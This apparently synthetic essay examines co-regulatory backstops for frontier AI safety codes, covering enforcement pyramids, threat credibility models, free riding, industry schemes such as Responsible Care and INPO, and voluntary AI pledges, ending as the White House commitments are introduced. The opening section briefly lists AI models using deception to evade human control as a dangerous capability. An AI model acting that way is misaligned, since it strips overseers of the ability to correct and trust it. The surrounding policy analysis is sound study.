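# Co-regulatory backstops for frontier AI safety codes

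## Voluntary codes, backstop powers and the enforcement pyramid

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, some of them have promised governments that they will test new models for dangerous abilities and guard against the risks they find. These commitments are voluntary, so no law requires a company to make or keep them. A co-regulatory backstop is a legal power to impose binding rules if an industry's own code is missing, too weak or ignored. Companies still write the first draft of the code, but they know that a public authority can replace it.

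Most of the theory about these powers predates frontier AI and comes from lawyers, economists and sociologists who studied how governments regulate coal mines, nursing homes, drug factories and polluters. They wanted to know why some firms obey rules that nobody is likely to enforce, while others exploit every concession.

### What a safety code contains

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, contains an early list of four minimum requirements for developers. They should assess a model's risks before release by testing it for dangerous capabilities and checking how reliably people can control it. They should let outside experts examine the model. They should follow a standard procedure for deciding from the results whether to release the model openly, release it with extra safeguards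 or not release it at all. They should also repeat the assessment when someone discovers abilities that the first tests missed. The dangerous capabilities described in the paper include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, enabling cyberattacks on a catastrophic scale, and using deception to evade human control.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses a longer list of nine practices. One is responsible capability scaling, in which a developer sets capability thresholds in advance and commits to particular safeguards at each. Companies usually set out these thresholds in their own documents, called safety frameworks. The list also covers security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and monitoring for misuse. Incident reporting has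 already gone from a voluntary commitment to a legal duty in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Governments began with voluntary codes partly because they did not know enough to write compulsory ones. Schuett and colleagues argue that the risks change quickly and nobody understands them well, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent improvements. Regulators have little expertise and little access to what goes on inside the companies. Voluntary codes were also quicker to introduce. The White House announced a set of company pledges in July 2023, less than three months after calling in the chief executives, whereas the EU did not finish passing the AI Act until May 2024.

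Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to protect the public by itself. Companies have too little incentive to finish testing a model before release, because they bear the whole cost of a delay, while much of the harm from skipping tests would fall on other people.

### From self-regulation to direct regulation

Forms of regulation differ in who writes the rules and who enforces them. Firms do both under self-regulation, and the state does both under direct regulation, often called command and control. Under co-regulation, which lies between the two, industry drafts the rules and a public authority approves, enforces or replaces them.

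*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) is the standard work on how to combine self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation. It gives a good example of self-regulation at its best. An American drug company sent three head-office inspectors to its Australian plant twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when. The book's example of co-regulation is a code for supermarket checkout scanners that Australian retailers negotiated with the Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups. The code gave customers any wrongly priced item free. Australia's online safety codes are also co-regulation, because industry bodies draft them and a regulator can register or replace them. The American coal mine safety act of 1977 is direct regulation, because Congress itself set minimum protection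 for miners.

### The pyramid of sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid as a way to decide when to punish companies and when to persuade them. They thought this question was more useful than the long-running argument between people who believed companies obey only when they fear tough penalties and people who believed gentle persuasion works.

A regulator starts at the base of the pyramid and moves up only if the firm does not cooperate. At the base, an inspector explains, advises and persuades, and most regulatory work goes no further. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. Above that, it temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and at the peak it revokes the licence permanently. A firm that begins to cooperate can move back down. The levels will differ between industries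 (these would suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking). The pyramid needs several levels, each harsher and less often used than the one below.

Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled pollution control as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both lose if both cheat. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The agency can be flexible or can insist on the letter of every rule. Scholz's illustrative figures give the sulphur that the firm removes and what it pays:

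| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency prevents 25 more tons of pollution by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict (the bottom right corner), which leaves the air dirtier and costs higher than if both had cooperated.

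The firm and the agency can avoid this outcome if they play repeatedly. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat: it is flexible in the first round, and afterwards copies the firm's previous move. Let δ be what a dollar due next round is worth to the firm today. Complying for ever costs the firm 2/(1 − δ) million dollars, and evading for ever costs 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is cheaper whenever δ is greater than ½, so a firm does better to comply if it expects to keep dealing with the agency and cares enough about future costs.

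That calculation assumes a firm cares only about profit, but Braithwaite's fieldwork among drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes suggested otherwise. Nursing home managers quite often spent heavily to comply when they faced almost no legal risk for doing nothing, and said they did so because it was the law or because the residents would benefit. Threats insulted such people and made them resist. Others, or the same people on another day, acted out of calculation and exploited regulators who only ever used persuasion. An inspector cannot know in advance which motive someone is acting on, and starting with persuasion and then escalating does the least damage if the first guess is wrong.

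### Why the top of the pyramid matters

Ayres and Braithwaite also claim, more surprisingly, that the harsher the sanction at the peak, the less often an agency will have to use its tougher sanctions. A firm that risks only a small fine has reason to drag out negotiations, since delay postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions. Delay is no longer worthwhile if each refusal brings the firm closer to losing its licence. A strong regulator also helps those inside a company who already want to comply. One nursing home administrator told the researchers that without inspectors the staff would have no power with the owner.

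A severe power on its own is not enough, and may be worse than a modest one. Some agencies have no effective weapon except withdrawing a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that no government will stand for it except in extraordinary cases, and station owners know this. The lower and middle levels make the top believable, because they let the agency answer each refusal with something it could actually do. (Economists have since modelled and tested when firms believe a threat to regulate.)

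The book's evidence for the claim is suggestive at most. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and they called one group "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close stations, but agencies of this type hardly ever used such powers or prosecuted anyone. The data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies did. An agency that never uses its powers may have secured compliance without them or may be afraid to confront its industry, and a count of enforcement actions cannot distinguish the two. A reputation for power is also easy to lose. In 1987 the Tribunal's own chairman publicly called it a toothless tiger because of gaps in its legislation. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, lists newer studies as evidence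 that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime.

### The pyramid of regulatory strategies

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a separate pyramid for whole industries rather than single firms, and a government that uses a backstop moves up it. At the base, the government leaves an industry to regulate itself. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which firms must write rules that the state then approves and enforces. Above it is command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the state writes the rules and officials choose when to punish. At the top is command regulation with non-discretionary punishment, in which officials must punish violations. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this last level to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy can see it will not retreat. Each step up gives the state more power to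 compel but makes regulation more rigid and adversarial.

A binding standard applies to every company in the industry, including those that behaved well, whereas a fine applies only to the company that broke the rule. An industry association therefore has a reason to discipline careless members before the government steps in. An individual company has a weaker reason to behave well, since it can rely on its rivals' good behaviour and still benefit from the lighter regulation that results.

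Enforced self-regulation is Ayres and Braithwaite's main proposal for the middle of this pyramid. Each company writes rules to fit its own business. Public interest groups comment on the draft, and a regulator approves it or sends it back as too lax. The company also sets up its own independent inspection group. If management overrules that group, the compliance director must tell the regulator or face criminal liability. The state can punish a breach of the approved rules even though the company wrote them. In co-regulation, as they use the term, the government instead negotiates with an industry association about one code for all its members. American laws that bind AI developers to their own safety frameworks are closer to enforced self-regulation.

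Ayres and Braithwaite use the word "backstop" when they discuss default rules, which a regulator could publish for any company without approved rules of its own. The regulator might set the default at what most firms would have agreed to anyway, which spares small firms the work of drafting. Or it might make the default deliberately unpleasant, so that companies propose an alternative and have to justify it. But a default can be too strict. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser, who showed that as a standard becomes stricter, the firms that comply perform better but more firms risk the penalty, so past some point a stricter standard lowers performance overall.

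### Capture and public interest groups

A long-recognized danger of cooperative regulation is that the regulator comes to see things as the industry does. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the conditions that allow cooperation also allow capture. In the study of 96 agencies, those least inclined to prosecute tended to regulate few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruit inspectors from the industry. This pattern could reflect trust or capture. The worry applies fully to a regulator for frontier AI, which would deal with a handful of companies and would probably have to hire much of its expertise from them.

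Rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion are the usual remedies for regulatory capture, but both prevent the long relationships that make cooperation possible. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose tripartism, in which the law brings in a public interest group as a third party. The group has access to all the information the regulator has and takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. It can also sue or prosecute under the same statute if the regulator will not. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently given trade unions something like these rights in workplace safety. Because an industry can capture such a group too, rival groups must be able to compete for its role.

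They call their case for this "purely theoretical" and concede that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no information. That requirement is demanding in AI, where an outside group would need to understand the tests and have access to their results.

### Meta-regulation

Much of a frontier safety code concerns a company's internal arrangements, such as how it tests, who decides on a release and what staff do when something goes wrong. Meta-regulation means requiring firms to have such arrangements and checking that they work. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) treats it as an alternative to the conventional choice between leaving businesses alone and controlling them by command. The terms in this field overlap, and Cary Coglianese and David Lazer say that what they call *Management-Based Regulation* resembles what Braithwaite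 calls enforced self-regulation.

Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, examined how companies regulate themselves from the inside in *The Open Corporation* (2002). *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker 2021) restates her argument that a company goes through three phases. It commits itself to regulating its own conduct, acquires people with the skills to do so, and builds that purpose into its everyday operations. At each phase, outside pressure can change what managers decide, and without continued pressure they may not respond properly at the next one. That pressure reaches the company through in-house lawyers, environmental managers and compliance staff. The state's job is to ensure that these staff have a system to work with and that the company keeps evaluating and correcting it.

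One objection is that firms will produce paperwork instead of safety. A company can write an excellent risk plan, file it and carry on as before, and a regulator who reads only plans will not know. Parker herself complains that meta-regulation often becomes something like this, with large organisations submitting plans for approval and no outsiders taking part.

One of Ayres and Braithwaite's stories shows how wide the gap can be. A medical director at a drug company suspected that a scientist had run only ten of 100 required safety trials and made up the other 90 to match. The results would not have revealed this. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used, which a government inspector would have found practically impossible. The story supports the objection, because the documents were worthless, but it also supports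 using internal inspectors, provided that someone makes sure they are independent.

Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defends meta-regulation against a book by Fiona Simon about electricity reform in Australia, on the ground that peer-reviewed research shows it can work. In Coglianese's view, the Australian regulators were passive and weak, and had abdicated rather than practised meta-regulation. The distinction is fair, although meta-regulation and abdication may be hard to tell apart until something fails. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, found in a theoretical model and in experiments that enough supervision of a self-regulating body restored good behaviour. The results suggest that the supervisor may need only to check that the body carries out its announced policies and to punish it if it does not. That would be a light burden for AI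 developers, but a company could avoid most of it by announcing few policies.

### Baldwin and Black's criticism

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) presents the objections to the pyramid alongside fifty interviews at Defra, the British ministry for the environment and food. The objection that matters most for frontier AI is that when a single breach could be disastrous, it may be right to go straight to the upper levels. Climbing one level at a time makes sense if everyone can survive the early failures.

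They also doubt that firms listen to regulators as closely as the pyramid requires. Industry culture or competition often influences a company more than inspectors do. A firm that hears from several regulators may also not know which to heed. For instance, Defra, local authorities and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping.

Agencies often fail to escalate to stronger sanctions. They may lack money, evidence or political support, or fear how business will react. Legislators may have given them no useful middle sanctions, or a top sanction so severe, such as revoking a major utility's licence, that nobody believes they will use it. The pyramid is also little help in detecting breaches, which has to come first. British fisheries inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels, and the national auditors thought it impossible to determine how many offences went undetected.

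Baldwin and Black also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the enforcement pyramid is unfair, because regulators treat a firm that does great harm and then cooperates more gently than one that commits a minor breach and disputes it.

Baldwin and Black advise regulators to consider how a firm thinks and operates, as well as its willingness to cooperate. Regulators should also take into account the institutions around them, how different regulatory tools interact, and whether the regime is achieving anything, and they should adjust as these factors change. This advice is sensible but takes considerable resources to follow, and Baldwin and Black acknowledge that putting it into effect is a challenge.

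Braithwaite had already conceded some of this. His later work still starts with negotiation but fits escalation to the firm, with more negotiation for the well-meaning, deterrence for the calculating, and loss of the licence for the incompetent or irrational. On his website, he describes starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption and says that flexible listening is more fundamental than the pyramid. He proposes that states too weak to escalate against powerful corporations enlist a network of other actors to help them do so. Parker notes that the pyramid is one chapter of a book whose larger subject is democratic participation.

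These replies answer the charge of rigidity well but address the risk of catastrophe less well. A regulator can set aside the presumption in favour of persuasion when the danger is great, but only if it learns of the danger in time and already has the powers at the top of the pyramid. This is a reason to legislate a backstop before it is needed, with duties to report test results and incidents.

### The pyramid applied to AI

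*The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (Lobel, 2025) applies the enforcement pyramid to AI. Lobel describes governance tools that range from soft to hard and from collaborative to adversarial, with the choice among them varying by context and over time. Lobel wants regulators to be willing to experiment with the whole range, and to pay attention to skills, market competition and infrastructure as well as restrictions.

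Schuett and colleagues ask how specific binding requirements should be, which bears directly on what a backstop should contain. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol is a rule. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new facts and suit a regulator who is unsure what good conduct looks like, but they are more expensive to enforce and leave companies unsure how to comply.

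Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory high-level principles, with detailed rules only where practice is settled enough. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The regime would then probably become more rule-based over time. They state the assumptions this advice depends on and say that anyone who disputes those assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

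Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, which is a problem for backstops. If they are right, an agency that rejects a poor industry code must then write a better one, the task it is worse at. It could instead set broad principles, which are easier to draft, but it would then face a long argument with every company that claims to comply already. Developers know how many qualified people the agency employs, so they can judge how likely it is to produce a replacement code.

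## When firms believe a threat to regulate

How seriously a developer takes a backstop depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses to write a decent code. Economists began to model this kind of choice in the 1990s, when governments were signing hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluters, often while threatening harsher measures. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives the examples of German energy companies threatened with a carbon tax and Norwegian firms threatened with a packaging tax. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews the research and cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them.

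A threat to regulate is credible if firms expect the regulator to have the power to carry it out and to prefer doing so if they do not comply. A regulator may lack that power, or may decide after a firm defies it that using the power is not worth the trouble.

### The most a firm will accept

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) analyses a regulator and a polluter who negotiate over how much pollution to cut, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. If the polluter signs, it pays the cost of the agreement, C. If it refuses, it faces a compulsory standard costing M with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing. So it signs if C is no more than p × M, the expected cost of refusing.

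*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), showed that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that suits them both. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when p, the probability of a law, is higher. If p is high enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

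Two more terms bring the condition closer to the position of an AI company. A standard takes time to write, and a cost that arrives in two years weighs less than the same cost today. Multiplying by d, a number between 0 and 1, allows for the delay. The company may also prefer to leave the market, at a cost E, as Google threatened to do with its search engine in Australia in 2021. The condition is then:

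C ≤ p × d × min(M, E)

The term min(M, E) is the smaller of the two costs, and the right-hand side is the highest code cost the company will accept. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | p | d | Smaller of M and E | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard costs 100 and leaving costs more | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| The same, with a one-in-four chance of the standard losing in court | 0.375 | 0.8 | 100 | 30 |
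| No risk in court, but leaving costs only 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 12 |
| A risk in court, and leaving costs only 30 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 30 | 9 |

Even in the first row, the threat of a standard costing 100 secures a code costing no more than 40. The third row is worse for a regulator. The company can leave at a cost of 30, so making the standard harsher by raising M from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. This limits Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a harsher sanction at the top of the pyramid makes firms more cooperative lower down. The claim should hold only up to the point at which firms would rather leave. A country that provides a small share of a developer's revenue reaches that point with a much milder sanction than several large markets acting together would.

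The p in the condition is the company's own estimate of how likely the agency is to act. An agency may intend to act and still get a weak code because the company remembers the last time the agency backed down. Two companies facing the same agency may hold different estimates, in which case one will sign and the other will not.

The condition also assumes that signing removes the threat, but companies may suspect that the government will legislate even after they sign. Suppose a company puts the chance of that at r and expects no credit under the new standard for what it has already spent. Its ceiling becomes (p − r) × d × min(M, E). In the first row of the table, an r of 0.2 lowers the ceiling from 40 to 24. So a regulator has to persuade companies that it will act if they refuse and hold off if they cooperate.

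### Whether the regulator would rather settle

The regulator carries out its threat only if the benefit of the standard, minus the cost of making and defending it, exceeds the benefit of accepting the weak code it has been offered. Suppose officials value a good standard at 60 and expect to spend 25 on staff, consultation and lawyers. Rejecting the code is then worth 35 to them, and they will accept any code worth more. If they also see a one-in-four chance of losing in court and ending up with nothing, rejecting the code is worth only 0.75 × 60 − 25 = 20.

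Legal risk weakens a backstop by lowering both the standard a company will accept and the standard the regulator will insist on. It also gives the company a better option than refusing outright, which is to offer a weak code, because the agency may well tolerate one even if it would certainly step in when there was no code at all. A company that can estimate how hard it would be for the agency to impose a replacement will offer a code just good enough that the agency would rather accept it than fight.

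The agency has more reason to carry out its threat if other industries are watching, because accepting one poor code encourages them to offer poor codes too. Regulating may then be sensible even if the agency loses more than it gains in the case at hand. The agency can also make it easier to regulate by drafting a standard before negotiations begin. Legislators can remove the agency's choice over whether to regulate by requiring a standard whenever a code falls short, although somebody must still decide whether it does.

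Segerson and Miceli took the probability of legislation as given. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) let the regulator raise it through effort, for example by gathering evidence that a law is necessary and would not ruin the industry. The regulator stops when raising the probability further would take more effort than it is worth. The value of raising it further is the gap between the best outcome and what the firm already does unprompted.

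Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best outcome is worth 100 and the regulator gives up 100p² to secure a law with probability p. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator's best choice of p is 0.5. If the firm has already made improvements worth 40, only 60 remains to be gained, so the best choice falls to 0.3 and the threat of legislation is weaker. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that unilateral self-regulation makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows it, because the firm negotiates under less pressure. If the regulator can legislate but not negotiate, self-regulation makes society better off.

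This result depends on how the threat works. Fleckinger and Glachant find that early self-regulation makes no difference to welfare in a variant where the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass. But the main version describes a real hazard for AI policy, where companies made voluntary commitments before most governments had any power to compel them. Those commitments may have improved safety while also weakening the effort to legislate.

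*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the probability of legislation as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. In the table's first row, a company that intends to refuse would gain 8 for every ten percentage points by which lobbying reduced p, so lobbying would be a better investment than safety if it cost less than that.

A threat can be credible without being certain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* identifies situations in which a government's best policy is to regulate with a probability below one, and in which it still wants to follow through later and has no reason to renegotiate. So a government that says "we may regulate" is not necessarily bluffing.

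### Free riding when the threat covers everyone

Dawson and Segerson illustrate how companies can rely on their rivals to prevent an industry-wide rule. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A firm that cuts its emissions by x units loses x² dollars of profit. The regulator will impose a tax of $4 a unit unless total emissions fall from 20 to 16. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units and pay tax on the remaining 8, leaving it with $64.

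If both firms join a voluntary scheme, each cuts 2 units and keeps $96. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4 units and keeps $84, while the other keeps $100.

| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

Joining is a firm's better choice only if the other firm stays out. So in equilibrium one firm does all the work to give the regulator its 16 units, and the other does none. The firm that joins still gets $84, compared with $64 if it stayed out too.

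With more firms, just enough join to make joining worthwhile. Suppose there are five of these firms, with an average target of 8 units each and the same $4 tax. Together they would have to cut 10 units. A firm that made the whole cut alone would be left with nothing, which is worse than the tax. Two firms could each cut 5 units and keep $75. A third would have no reason to join, because the target would already be met, and neither of the two could leave without bringing on the tax. There is also an equilibrium in which no firm joins, because none gains by going first. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to settle on the equilibrium that meets the target, because none does worse there and some do better. This is plausible if the firms can talk to each other.

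The scheme is also wasteful. The two volunteers give up $50 of profit between them to achieve what five firms sharing the work could have done for $20.

Dawson and Segerson conclude that free riding raises the cost of a voluntary scheme without defeating it. That conclusion applies less well to frontier AI. With pollution, only the total matters, so one firm's extra cuts make up for another's neglect. If one AI developer releases a model that helps people build biological weapons, extra testing by its rivals does not make up for it. The industry's safety depends heavily on its least careful developer, which is also the one most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

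The kind of threat matters too. Dawson and Segerson's free riders profit because a tax takes money from firms on top of the cost of cutting pollution. If the regulator instead threatened a standard requiring each firm to make its fair share of the cuts, firms would meet the target voluntarily only if all of them joined, because a firm doing more than its share would be worse off than under the standard. But the industry would then gain nothing from the voluntary scheme and might as well wait for the standard. A regulator that wants a voluntary code therefore needs to threaten something noticeably worse than the code. Applying the threat only to companies that refuse to sign would also remove most of the incentive to free ride, since a company could no longer avoid the threat by relying on others to sign.

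Other models give less reason for optimism about industry agreements. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can make an agreement less likely when there are many firms. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines what the regulator can get. If something similar applies to AI, a code that needs every leading developer's consent will be about as strong as the most reluctant developer will allow.

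### Commitments in a race

Pollution models leave out the pressure to be first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The winner takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skipped precautions loses everything with probability p_r, the risk of disaster. Over time, teams copy whichever strategies earn the most.

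If both teams skip precautions, they finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. Both would therefore do better being safe when p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness still spreads unless p_r exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the figure used in most of the simulations, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the teams face a dilemma because they would do better if both were safe, but they mostly are not.

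Han and colleagues then let the teams commit to safety before they race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a team breaks it, its rival or an outside institution can slow that team down as punishment. Nobody punishes a team that declines to commit. In the dilemma zone, this arrangement reduced unsafe behaviour compared with punishing all unsafe teams, most clearly when punishing also hurt the punisher. It also left teams free to move fast when the risk was low, which blanket punishment sometimes prevented. When rivals had to do the punishing and it hurt them as much as it hurt the team they punished, some teams made commitments and broke them.

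Commitments help even though refusing carries no penalty, because the most successful strategy in the dilemma zone, when rivals do the punishing, is conditional. Teams that follow it take precautions only against a rival that has also committed, so a team that refuses gains no head start. This works in the model but would be an alarming policy for a real developer, since it means dropping safety measures whenever a competitor will not promise to keep them.

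Social welfare in the model also includes only the teams' own earnings. In a disaster, the careless team loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed, which is why moving fast at a 30% risk of disaster can count as the best outcome. Including harm to the public would shrink the range in which speed is best, perhaps to nothing. Han and colleagues also did not fit the figures to any real industry. Their result is better evidence for enforcing companies' promises than for relying on companies to make them.

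### Keeping the promise

A company that signs a code to avoid a standard still has to decide whether to follow it. If complying costs C, the chance of being caught is q, and the loss if caught is F, the company expects to save money by ignoring the code whenever C is greater than q × F. If the code costs 40 and the chance of detection is one in five, the company has a financial reason to comply only if it would lose at least 200 when caught. The threat that led it to sign may not guarantee a loss that large, because by the time anyone notices a breach, the official who made the threat may have moved on and the legislature may have lost interest.

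One example is Responsible Care, a programme created in 1989 by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run programmes for cutting waste, for instance, but let each company decide how much to cut.

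Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems in the scheme.

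In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The 130 to 160 firms in the programme owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

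The firms that joined were larger, better known and dirtier for their type of business than those that did not. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, so they are more confident that membership did not make firms better than that it made them worse. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before.

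This is good evidence that a code without outside checks or penalties can attract companies that want the reputation without doing the work. However, members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study did not cover accidents or worker safety, which the codes also addressed, and its statistical models explained only a little of the variation between firms. It also could not test the effect of a regulatory threat, because it had no comparable group of chemical companies that faced one.

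King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They draw on Joseph Rees's 1994 study, which judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission inspected and ordered a shutdown.

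INPO is the best-known example of an industry body whose power came from a regulator that seldom had to act, which fits the enforcement pyramid. But it is one case, and its other advantages could explain some or all of its success. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they compete intensely, and no AI regulator has the detailed technical knowledge that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had.

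### Evidence on threats themselves

Laboratory experiments can vary the threat while holding everything else constant. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) tested schemes in which a group avoids a tax if it voluntarily keeps total pollution down, including one that Segerson and Wu (2006) had proposed. The severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate were critical to the results. The effect of severity fits the basic model, in which a larger M raises the ceiling, and the effect of communication suggests that groups can overcome free riding if they can talk. But real competitors cannot always talk freely or punish each other. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its own members.

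Most evidence on real legislative threats comes from case studies. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) examined voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the prospect of legislation did much to bring them about. Case studies are good evidence of why companies made an agreement, but much weaker evidence of how often threats succeed, because industries that ignored a threat leave no agreement to study.

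Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulate themselves under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep it.

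The finding about explicit threats weakens the case for using a backstop as an ultimatum. Threats may crowd out a company's sense of obligation, as Braithwaite saw among nursing home managers, or the EPA may have threatened the facilities it trusted least, which would have performed worse anyway. Short and Toffel used existing records and did not assign threats at random, so their study cannot fully rule out the second explanation. Either way, a commitment made under threat is weak evidence of later conduct. The finding about inspections suggests that a backstop works better when officials check companies regularly without explicitly threatening to use their power. It also suggests that a code is unlikely to reform a company that already ignores its legal duties.

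Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Ayres and Braithwaite's theory more directly by surveying large Australian businesses about their dealings with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator. They found only partial support for the theory. Even if businesses that met a flexible but firm regulator also report better compliance, it is hard to tell from a survey which caused the other, because an agency that follows the theory is gentler with businesses that are already cooperating.

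Parker had earlier found a problem with escalation in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of the ACCC's action against price-fixing cartels. She described an agency enforcing a law that many business people did not regard as morally serious. Companies treated mild penalties as a cost of doing business, but they thought severe ones were unfair and complained to politicians, who could restrain the agency. She called this the compliance trap, and argued that an agency cannot escape it without political support for the law it enforces.

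Parker studied one agency and one kind of offence, so her account explains how a trap can form but not how common it is. The simple model treats each threat separately, whereas her account adds that carrying one out can change p for the next. Companies will take the regulator's next threat more seriously if the public thinks it was right, but they will learn that resistance works if ministers respond to the complaints by cutting its powers. An AI regulator would be especially exposed to such a backlash before any serious accident, when it would be imposing costs on popular products to prevent harms that most people have never seen.

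## White House, Seoul and British pledges with no legal power behind them

The American and British governments have both collected safety promises from frontier AI developers, but neither had the legal power to impose a standard on a company that broke its promise or refused to make one. These pledges show roughly what developers do when the only consequences of a breach are embarrassment and some chance that a legislature will react later. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers company commitments the weakest design, but includes them because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

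### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

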